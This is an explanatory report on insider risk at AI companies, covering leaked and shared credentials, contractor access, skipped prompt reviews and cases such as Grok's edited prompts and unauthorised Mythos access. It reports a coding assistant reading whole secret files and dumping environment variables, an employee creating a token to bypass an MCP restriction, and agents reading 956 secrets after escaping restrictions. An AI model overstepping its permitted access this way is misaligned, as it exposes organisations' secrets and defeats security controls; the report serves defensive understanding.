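# Insider risk in AI development teams: shared credentials, skipped reviews, and the evidence for training and adversarial exercises

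## What is insider risk in an AI development team?

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems harms that organisation, whether carelessly, deliberately or because someone deceived them. Insiders include employees, contractors, interns and vendors' staff. In an AI development team, an insider might leave an access key in a public file, change a live chatbot without anyone checking the change or, much more rarely, copy confidential designs for a rival. Insiders already have access, whereas much security work assumes an outside attacker who has to break in.

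### Definitions

Insider risk predates AI, and its official US vocabulary comes largely from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An engineer who left in March but still knows how the training systems work is therefore still an insider. The definition also covers vendors' employees, and so applies to the contractor-linked access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

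CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes insider threat as the potential for an insider to use their access or understanding to harm the organisation, "wittingly or unwittingly". This includes malicious, complacent and unintentional acts, and the harm can be to the secrecy, correctness or availability of data. Both selling a training set and accidentally deleting it are therefore covered.

The CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which studies insider incidents, now uses the word "risk" rather than "threat", and its handbook has changed title from *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* to *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. Carnegie Mellon's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) states that the goal of an insider programme is to reduce the risks to critical assets to acceptable levels, and the first practice it lists is to know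 what those assets are. This aim is more modest than catching every bad employee, and probably more useful for an AI development team, because the team has to decide which of its assets matter and how much risk of losing them it will accept.

There is disagreement over whether AI agents count as insiders, which matters directly to AI companies. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, adding material on remote work and on people's use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-software company SailPoint, went further in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, arguing that the category now includes machine accounts and AI agents. His company sells tools for managing such accounts, so his argument calls for some caution.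 An agent with a valid login can do the same damage as a human insider, but reserving the word for people has an advantage, because a person gave the agent its access and can answer for it.

### The careless, the deceived and the malicious

CISA's older scheme, which ATARC's *Insider Risk Best Practices* (2025) repeats, divides insiders into intentional and unintentional, and the unintentional into negligent and accidental. It has no separate category for people whom attackers trick. Intel 471, a company that sells intelligence about cybercriminals, sorts insiders into negligent, manipulated and malicious, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*. This split is worth keeping because the remedies differ.

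A careless insider creates a security gap without meaning harm, for instance by reusing a password or installing unapproved software. A Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026 describes an example at OpenAI. Three people familiar with the company said employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tooling regularly. The report relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI did not dispute the past practice in the reply that Reuters printed.

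A deceived insider can give an attacker access the attacker could not otherwise get. One common method places a fake login page between the employee and the real one. The employee types the password and approves the second check on their phone. The page passes both along, and the attacker keeps the session token, a small piece of data that tells the service this user has already logged in. Clear examples involving AI companies are harder to find, and the nearest in the Reuters report dates from July 2026. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems. Reuters did not report that anyone at OpenAI had fallen for a trick, so the case shows outsiders acting with staff access but does not establish that they got it through deception.

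A malicious insider knowingly misuses their access for money, a new job or revenge. The clearest AI example is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets.

These kinds of insider risk are hard to tell apart during an incident. Booth points out that when somebody uses legitimate credentials, it is very difficult to know whether the cause is malice, a mistake or an outsider who has taken over the account. In all three cases, the log shows a valid user downloading files.

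### What an AI team holds, and who can reach it

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) names weights, code and data among the components of an AI system that need protection. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society, and it discloses that several of its writers work for firms that sell AI security services. An ordinary AI team has other things to lose as well. The last column of the table below describes a common arrangement, though companies differ a good deal.

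| Asset | What theft or damage could mean | Who can usually reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights: the numbers a model learned in training | Whoever copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards | A limited group of researchers, the engineers who run storage and the live service, and the software that loads the model |
| Training data | Exposure of personal or licensed material; "poisoning", in which somebody plants examples that teach the model something harmful | Data scientists, labelling contractors, data suppliers |
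| Code | A shortcut to the company's methods, or a hidden flaw in its products | Most engineers, often well beyond their own projects |
| System prompts: the standing instructions a live model receives before any user's message | A small edit changes the answers that every user gets | Product engineers and whoever can edit the live settings |
| Credentials | Entry to everything else in this table | The holder, and anyone who can open the file or chat where a copy sits |
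| Computing power | Somebody else's workload on the company's bill, or a stalled training run | Researchers who submit jobs, and infrastructure staff |
| Test environments | A weak side door into other systems, or a way out for a model under test | Researchers, who also tend to alter them |

Weights get the most attention, and some companies set special security levels for them, but code and written notes are usually much easier to reach. The five people who spoke to Reuters said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights.

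Wide internal access also lets an outsider get more from a single stolen login. According to OpenAI, the hacker who took details of its GPT-4 model in 2023 reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. I think most readers would find it worrying that access to those channels was enough, though the statement was meant to reassure.

### Credentials, permissions and reviews

A credential is anything that proves a user's identity to a system, such as a password, a door badge or an API key (a string that lets a program use a service, with the use charged to the key's owner). The system checks the credential and not the person holding it, so once two people share a credential, the record of who did what is no longer reliable. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors in the Ding case, an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make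 it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting his own company.

A service account is an account for software rather than for a single named person. For example, a program that retrains a model every night needs permission to read the data and write the weights, so it logs in to a service account with a stored key, called a secret. These accounts often have broad access, and several people may know the key.

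Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. It tends to erode as employees accumulate access over their years at a company and that access is rarely reviewed, a pattern Intel 471 calls permissions creep. A release review is the set of checks a model, prompt or piece of code must pass before it goes live.

### One change, from notebook to live service

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant, and a data scientist notices that it misreads refund requests. Her fix would typically pass through seven stages, though small teams merge some of them.

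1. Notebook. She experiments in a notebook, a document that holds code and results side by side. To load past customer chats, the notebook needs a credential for the data store.
2. Repository. She moves the working code into the team's shared repository, which keeps every version, and a colleague reads the change before accepting it.
3. Training run. An automated program picks up the accepted code, trains the model under a service account and writes new weights to storage.
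4. Testing. The team runs the new model in a sandbox, compares it with the old one and tries to make it misbehave.
5. Release review. Named people look at the test results, the data and the plan for undoing the change, and then approve or refuse it.
6. Deployment. Another service account copies the approved version into the live service, often for a small share of users first.
7. Live operation. Engineers watch the service and can still alter its settings, including the system prompt.

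The review at stage 5 stops a change only if the deployment system blocks anything without an approval. If the review is a rule that the system doesn't enforce, anyone with the deployment credential can go from the notebook straight to stage 6. Shared credentials therefore often make it possible to skip reviews. A system prompt is even easier to change, because an edit at stage 7 needs no new training run. The changes to the prompts of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were edits of this kind.

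### Ding, Li and Alfozan

Three malicious or allegedly malicious cases have drawn most of the attention, and they stand at very different points in the courts.

Of these cases, only Linwei Ding's has led to a conviction. He joined Google in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022, according to the indictment, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files at trial, while an earlier indictment alleged more than 1,000. His lawyers argued that a wide range of Google staff and contractors could open many of the documents, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reported. The jury rejected that defence and convicted him on seven counts of economic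 espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August 2026 because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

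The claims against Xuechen Li remain allegations. xAI sued Li, its former engineer, in August 2025 and accused him of taking trade secrets to a new job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin soon temporarily barred him from any generative AI role there, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported. xAI then sued OpenAI separately. Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026 after finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI secrets, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. Neither ruling decided whether Li took anything, which is the subject of the suit against him.

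Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, faces a criminal charge of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. Colleagues found it two days later, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October. According to the complaint, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, he had no authority to enter that room. Prosecutors also say that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia. This allegation is the part of the case most particular to an AI company, because an assistant that can search all internal documents makes an insider's work faster.

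The suspicion that Alfozan was spying has since weakened. In November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at the next hearing they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

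### How much is carelessness?

Cases like these reach the courts and newspapers, but a key pasted into the wrong file mostly does not, so a count of headlines would badly overstate malice. Intel 471 judges that negligent insiders "likely" create the most risk to cloud services, followed by manipulated insiders, and that the two groups together account for most incidents, but it gives no percentage. Its only hard count covers malice alone, with 41 insider-related posts on underground forums in 2025, of which 19 sought an insider and 14 claimed to have one. These posts are advertisements by criminals, some of whom may be lying, and much of the trade happens in private channels, so the count cannot be used to calculate what share of incidents are malicious.

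The SC Media column *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* states that insider threats account for 60% of all data breaches, crediting unnamed "industry reports". Such a figure means little unless the reader knows what was counted. The insider share is much higher if stolen passwords count as insider incidents than if only staff's own actions do. Surveys of security managers include small mistakes that never become breaches, while collections of breach investigations leave them out and so make malice look more common. Much of this research also comes from companies with a financial interest in the results, because they sell protection against insider threats. Intel 471 is one of them, but it ranks carelessness above malice even though its business is tracking criminals, which is some reason to believe the ranking.

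## How do credentials get shared and leaked in AI work?

Careless exposure of a credential usually starts when an engineer pastes a key into a file, chat message or settings page so she can use it in a second place, then forgets about the copy. Sharing a credential means letting a second person use it, and a leak occurs when a copy reaches somebody who should never have had it. Sharing creates more places a key can leak from, because everyone who receives it has to keep it somewhere.

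AI work uses a lot of credentials. The data scientist in the customer-support example needs one for the data store, a token to download her starting model, a key for the service that records her experiments, and probably a key for a commercial model that grades the answers. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in code published on GitHub during 2025. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than the year before.

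### Notebooks and configuration files

A notebook can still contain a key after its owner deletes it from the code. Suppose a data scientist types a key into a notebook to get a download working, and prints her settings to see why it fails. Later she moves the key somewhere safer. The printed settings, including the key, remain in the notebook's saved output, where anyone she sends the notebook to can read them. If she clears the output only after committing the notebook to a repository, the key remains in the repository's history.

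For its *Exposure Report*, the cloud-security company Wiz scanned GitHub and found keys from LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications. The keys were in notebooks, Python files and .env files, and some gave permission to manage LangChain's own organisation account on LangSmith, its monitoring service. LangChain fixed the problem promptly after Wiz reported it.

A .env file is a short text file that lists a program's settings, including its keys. It helps keep keys out of code, so the code can go into the shared repository while the .env file stays on the laptop. This works only if the repository's list of files to ignore includes the .env file, and a new project may not have such a list yet. Colleagues also share these files whole, so a new team member who needs one key may receive eight without anyone deciding that she should have the other seven.

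Newer AI tools have added another file where credentials can leak. Many AI applications now connect to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the user describes each connection in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub. It puts much of the blame on popular setup guides, which often recommend writing the key directly into the file. In one of these files, Wiz found a key from ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, that gave enterprise-level access. Some of the people who leaked these keys were probably following instructions, so it seems a little unfair to call all of it carelessness.

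### Experiment trackers and public demos

Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases record the settings, scores and output of each training run so that a team can compare them. Anyone with a leaked tracker key can read all those records. Wiz reported that several employees' leaked Weights & Biases keys at one unnamed company exposed the training data of many private models. Trackers can also expose keys for other systems. If an engineer types a key into the command that starts a run, the tracker may save that command with the run's settings, where everyone on the project can see it. GitGuardian found that leaks of Weights & Biases keys in public code tripled in 2025, but it did not give a starting number.

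Credentials also leak through public demos, which researchers publish to show their models working and which several platforms let them put online in minutes. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, collected 972,546 public applications from three such platforms (Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope) and found 3,418 different tokens written into 4,846 of them. Most of the tokens were in the source code, and the rest were in container images, which bundle an application with the software it needs to run.

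Developers often build on ready-made container images, so they can copy someone else's credentials into their own applications without ever seeing them. The image of an official Replicate application contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and Gu and colleagues found the same token in the images of 76 other applications.

Some developers leaked secrets even though they followed the platform's rules. Hugging Face lets developers store secrets in the platform's settings instead of in the code. But an application can still print a secret into its log while it runs, and the researchers found that any Hugging Face user could read the logs of any public application. Their software flagged 936 applications as possible leaks. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which would imply about 176 among all 936. The false alarms came mainly from programs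 that printed only a few characters of the secret, or printed it only when a call failed.

Visitors' keys can leak through the same logs. Gu and colleagues used a language model to sort the kinds of user input that applications log, and it identified 138 applications that recorded credentials such as OpenAI keys. A researcher who enters the team's key into a stranger's demo may therefore be publishing it.

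### Team keys, cluster accounts and contractor logins

A team-wide API key is probably the most common form of sharing. Somebody creates one key on the company's account with a model provider and posts it in the team's channel, and the provider's bill and usage records then list everyone's use under one customer. GitGuardian reports that about 28% of the incidents it studied began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, the ticketing system Jira and the internal wiki Confluence. These incidents were 13 percentage points more likely to be classed as critical than those found only in code. People tend to send keys by message when something has broken and a colleague needs access quickly, and systems that need quick fixes are often important.

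Credentials can also be exposed through shared accounts on a cluster, a group of linked computers that runs training jobs. Some teams use one login per project so that files and jobs have a single owner and anyone on the team can restart a failed run. But tools that download models or send results to a tracker often save the user's token in the account's home folder. A researcher who signs in to Hugging Face from the shared account may leave her personal token there, letting colleagues act under her name, perhaps without noticing. Scanners of public code don't cover private clusters, so outsiders have little idea how common this is.

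A labelling or testing contractor holds accounts on the AI company's systems, assigns them to its own staff and replaces those staff as contracts change. If the accounts have generic names, the AI company may not know who is using them on a given day. It also relies on the contractor to report when someone leaves.

### Personal GitHub accounts

Engineers often keep one GitHub account across several jobs and use it for both work and hobby projects. A company that scans only its own repositories for secrets will miss a script that an employee uploads to a personal account. Wiz therefore searched the accounts of staff and outside contributors too. One company where it found a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, so the secret was presumably in somebody's own account or in a leftover copy of code.

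Deleted copies of code can still leak credentials. A fork is a personal copy of somebody else's repository, and its contents can remain reachable after its owner deletes it. Wiz found a deleted fork containing a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company on the AI 50, Forbes's list of prominent private AI firms. The company did not give Wiz permission to name it.

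A single upload can give outsiders access to a company's AI models, as two leaks of xAI keys showed in 2025. In May, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, KrebsOnSecurity, that an xAI employee had published a key on GitHub that gave access to private models, some of them apparently built for use with data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian had warned the employee about two months earlier, and the key still worked at the end of April. In July, Krebs reported that an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had also published code containing an xAI key, which gave access to dozens of the company's models.

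GitGuardian found 6,273 leaked xAI keys in public code during 2025, and most presumably belonged to customers who pay for the ordinary service. A thief who takes a customer's key can run up the customer's bill and perhaps read some stored data. A developer's key for unreleased models is far more valuable, but a scanner detects both as the same kind of string.

### Coding assistants that read credential files

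A coding assistant can copy a secret that no one pasted into it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases made public in November 2026 by NordLayer, a security company that sells a tool for monitoring how staff use AI. In one, a quality-assurance engineer asked an assistant to check proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an environment file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service.

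The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to the outside company that runs the model. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it listed every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. Its output then included the sentence "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and a recommendation to replace the exposed credentials.

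In the other case, an employee chose to create an API token because the company's MCP connection seemed to block the assistant from reading Confluence pages. The employee had asked whether a token would give another way in, and it did. The token was a valid credential belonging to a real user, but it bypassed a restriction set by the company's security team. TechRadar notes that the employee may have wanted only convenience.

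NordLayer sells a product for spotting such behaviour and did not name the companies, so the two cases show that this can happen but not how often. The mechanism is believable, though, because it requires no attacker and no malfunction. An assistant that needs one token reads the whole file that contains it. Keeping the GitLab token in its own file would have prevented most of the damage.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace where a key can go after it enters a model's input. It may remain in the conversation history, the logs, the assistant's long-term memory, any code the model generates and error messages from failed calls. These systems are designed to keep and retrieve text, so removing every copy afterwards is difficult. The researchers work for Corvic AI and also test its credential vault in the paper, but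 their account of how the copies spread does not depend on whether the vault works.

Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted code leaks secrets more often. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the public code changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The comparison does not isolate the assistant's effect. People may use Claude Code more for new projects that connect to many outside services, which need more keys, and beginners may also use it more. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool, since a developer still decides what to publish.

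Agents that escape their restrictions can collect secrets on a much larger scale. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### How common are these leaks?

Three studies give numbers, and they count quite different things.

| Study | What it searched | What it found | Main reason for caution |
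| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitGuardian | Code added to public GitHub in 2025 | 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, up 81% | The company sells secret detection, and many detected secrets may no longer work |
| Wiz | GitHub material linked to the Forbes AI 50 companies | Verified leaks at 65% of the companies analysed | The company sells cloud security, and one leaked key is enough to count |
| Gu and colleagues | 972,546 public AI applications | 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications | The count relies on an automatic scanner and leaves out private applications |

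Wiz started with the 50 companies on the Forbes list and dropped the few with no presence on GitHub. It searched old versions of code, deleted forks, automated build logs and the short snippets that GitHub calls gists. To find employees' accounts, it started with public membership lists, then added followers, contributors and people with matching accounts on related sites. This search went much deeper than a normal scan and was roughly what a patient attacker would do. The word "verified" suggests that researchers tested the keys, but a test shows only that a key worked on the day it was tested.

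The 65% figure is an imperfect measure of how careless AI companies are, because a company with thousands of employees and contributors has thousands of chances to leak the one key that gets it counted. Size is not the only factor, though. Wiz found no leak at one company with 60 public repositories and 28 members, and thinks the company probably has a solid system for managing secrets. The report does not compare AI companies with other industries, so it cannot show that they do worse than, say, banks.

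GitGuardian's total counts any text that its software recognises as a secret, including keys that may have expired or been cancelled. Kenney and colleagues raise the same problem with an earlier GitGuardian count and add that the total also depends on the rules for removing duplicates. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) of the 24,008 secrets in MCP-related files were valid. But an outsider often cannot test a password for an internal system, so the 8.8% is better read as a minimum. GitGuardian estimates that a team that looked only at confirmed secrets would miss 46% of the critical ones.

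The number of new secrets leaked on GitHub rose 34% in 2025, but the number of changes people published rose 43%, so secrets per change fell by about 6%. Secrets per active developer stayed nearly level, since the number of developers grew 33%. Leaked secrets for AI services rose 81%, much faster than any of these totals. Most likely, many more people are using AI services and handling their keys about as badly as developers handled other keys before.

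GitGuardian says that internal repositories, which outsiders cannot search, are roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written into the code. Developers probably take less care when they believe only colleagues can see the file. Even without a public leak, every employee with access to an internal repository effectively shares the secrets in it, and an intruder who steals one login can search for the rest.

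Gu and colleagues found tokens in about 0.5% of the applications they examined, far below Wiz's 65% for companies. The two figures are compatible because an application is one small project, while a company has hundreds of people and years of old files. Most of Gu's team work at QI-ANXIN, a Chinese security company, but they do not appear to be promoting a product and have published their tool. Hugging Face already scans for secrets, so the tokens they found there are ones its scanning had missed.

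### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to a few dozen organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A group of outsiders was using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, relying on one anonymous person and documentation its reporters had viewed. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes it hard to doubt that they had access.

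The extract from Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* gives the fullest account of the method. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and searched for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that scanned sites such as GitHub. One person had permission to use Anthropic models and the software for evaluating them through contract work for a company that evaluates the models. Bloomberg chose not to name the company.

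Because permission to use some Anthropic models does not reveal the address of an unannounced one, the group had to guess the address of Mythos. It guessed correctly, based on the format Anthropic had used for the addresses of other models. Details of that format had become public through a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers train their models.

After that, the group used the model regularly. The source told Bloomberg that its members avoided cybersecurity questions and asked for things like simple websites, hoping Anthropic would not notice them. The source also claimed that the group could access several other unreleased Anthropic models.

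Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told reporters that it had no evidence of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. The details about the contractor's role, the guessed address, the harmless prompts and the other models all come from Bloomberg's source. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, again citing Bloomberg. VKTR, a site covering AI at work, reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Coverage from that month does not settle any of these questions.

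Several later retellings say the group exploited shared accounts. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that outsiders used "shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorized contractors", and it bases its advice to security managers on that claim. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* has a similar sentence. The long extract from Bloomberg on Slashdot describes one person who had their own permission and does not mention shared accounts.

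The shared-account story is therefore unconfirmed, and Mythos is not a documented case of it. Sharing may still have happened in a narrower sense. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the users got in through the credentials of a forum member who worked for the contractor. If several people used that login, the member shared a credential. But nobody has reported whether the member handed it over or opened the sessions personally while the others watched.

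If the source's account is right, the more basic failure was that the contractor's permission covered too much. The contractor apparently had a login for evaluating other models, and it opened Mythos as well. Knowing a restricted model's address should not be enough to use it, because the service can check whether a login is approved for that model. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the companies Anthropic had approved, so a leak was close to inevitable. His estimate is a guess, but a reasonable one, and his point applies even if every one of those people had an individual account.

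### What a shared credential takes away

When twelve people share one key, the log can show that the key downloaded the training data at two in the morning, but not who used it. Any of the twelve can truthfully say it could have been somebody else, and the innocent cannot clear themselves. Other records, such as the laptop's network address, sometimes help, but several people working through the same cluster account may share that address too.

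Sharing credentials also makes it harder to remove access when somebody leaves. If everyone has their own credentials, the company can cancel the leaver's without affecting anyone else. With a shared key, it has to issue a new one to the whole team and find and update every program that uses it. If a nightly job breaks because nobody knew it depended on the key, the team will be slower to change the key next time. The company may decide to trust the former colleague and leave the key unchanged, in which case that person can still use it.

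GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian does not say how many of these secrets had several users, so the result does not show how much of the delay in revoking them comes from sharing. Some owners probably never learned of the leak. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to notify affected companies and people of leaks failed to reach anyone or got no reply. Credentials that expire automatically after a few hours avoid part of this problem.

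A shared key also tends to gain permissions, because it has to allow everything that any of its users needs. If eleven people only read the customer chats and one sometimes deletes old ones, a single shared key lets all twelve delete them. The team can't limit each person to the access they need (least privilege) unless each person has their own credential. A provider can cap spending on each key, but a cap high enough for the whole team's busiest day would still let a thief spend that much every day.

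### A worked example

Suppose 12 people share one key, and each keeps two copies of it, perhaps one in a .env file and one in a chat message. That makes 24 copies. Suppose also that each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, and that the copies leak independently of one another. The chance that a given copy stays safe is 0.99, so the chance that all 24 stay safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself 24 times, which is about 0.786. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

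1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.214, or about 21% a year.

The 1% is an invented figure to show how the arithmetic works, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.1% per copy the yearly chance would be about 2.4%, and at 5% it would be about 71%. The number of copies matters in the same way:

| Copies of the key | Chance of at least one leak in a year, at 1% per copy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 12 (one each) | 11% |
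| 24 (two each) | 21% |
| 30 (two each, plus two each left behind by three former colleagues) | 26% |
| 48 (four each) | 38% |

Two copies per person may well be too few. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2.0, an attack in November 2025 that stole credentials from developers' computers and machines that build software automatically. On 6,943 compromised machines it found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets, or about nine per secret. These are not nine independent risks, because many were probably copies of the same secret on the same machine, and a thief who controls the machine gets them all at once.

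The example's weakest assumption is that copies leak independently. If all 24 copies were in the same chat channel, they would leak together or not at all, and the yearly chance would be 1%. With no assumption about how the leaks are related, the chance is between 1% and 24%. Real teams fall in between, because some copies are stored together and others are scattered across personal laptops.

Giving each of the 12 people a separate key would not by itself change the 21% yearly chance of a leak, because there would still be 24 copies. But each leak could expose less. If only one person's key allowed deletion, only two copies could give a thief that power, and the yearly chance of a leak that allowed deletion would drop from 21% to about 2%. The company would also know whose key had leaked, and could cancel it while the other 11 people carried on working.

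## How do release reviews get skipped?

Skipping a release review lets an insider's change reach users before anyone has checked it. The insider usually doesn't need to steal credentials, because their own login can already alter the live service.

People use "skipped" for four different failures. A review is bypassed when a rule requires it and somebody releases the change without it. It is absent when no rule covers that kind of change, so staff can release something unchecked without breaking a rule. It is compressed when it takes place but reviewers have too little time to find much. It is overruled when reviewers raise a doubt and the people in charge release the change anyway.

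The remedies differ. A deployment system that refuses unapproved changes would stop a bypass but not an overruled review, because somebody with authority approved the change. Calling all four "skipping" also tends to put the blame on the wrong people, since only a bypass involves an employee breaking a rule.

### One line, two routes

For example, a customer-support assistant might misread refund requests. Retraining it would be slow, so a product engineer adds a line to the system prompt: "If a customer mentions money, offer the refund form." The assistant will now also offer refunds to customers who ask the price of something they haven't bought, although the new line looks harmless.

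If the team has a good process for prompt changes, the line goes through six steps.

1. She adds it to the copy of the prompt in the team's repository, with a note of the reason.
2. An automated test runs the old and new prompts on several hundred saved conversations, including many that have nothing to do with refunds. The mistake about prices would probably show up here.
3. A colleague who did not write the line reads it alongside the test results.
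4. The person responsible for the assistant approves it, and the deployment system checks for that approval before it does anything.
5. The system gives the new prompt to about 1% of users while the team compares their conversations with everybody else's.
6. All users get the new prompt, and the team keeps the old one ready.

On the short route, she opens the settings page of the live service, pastes in the line and clicks save. The change reaches every customer at once, and it is first tested when customers ask about prices. This might take two minutes, compared with a day for the long route.

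Teams keep a faster release route because they sometimes need it. When a live assistant starts giving dangerous answers, nobody wants to wait for a 1% trial before releasing a fix. The route becomes a risk when anyone can use it at any time and nobody checks afterwards what was released through it.

### Going round a required review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. For several hours, the bot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including questions about how many times HBO had changed its name and about a baseball player's salary.

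xAI answered late the next day. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this broke its internal policies. It also admitted that somebody had got round its "existing code review process for prompt changes", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. So xAI did have a review, but at least one person could change the live prompt without passing through it.

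The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the extra checks would have stopped the edit. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a bad line after it goes live, but only if the published copy matches the one in use. A monitoring team shortens the time a bad line does damage.

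The public account of the incident comes almost entirely from xAI. The company did not name the person, say what happened to them or explain in detail how they avoided the review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a junior engineer found a gap or a senior one had the power to ignore the process, and a technical block works much better in the first case. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, written that week, doubted that xAI would follow through and noted that the company had just missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor, but the missed deadline is a matter of fact, not opinion.

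A similar but milder incident had occurred in February, when users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), an employee made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, and he denied that Musk was involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

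Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", since the open prompt had let users catch the problem. That description is generous, because the public did the reviewing after release. His appeal to culture also suggests that xAI relied on staff to know they should ask. He did not say whether a written rule required a review in February, so the review may have been absent rather than skipped. By May, xAI had a review for prompt changes, and it also failed.

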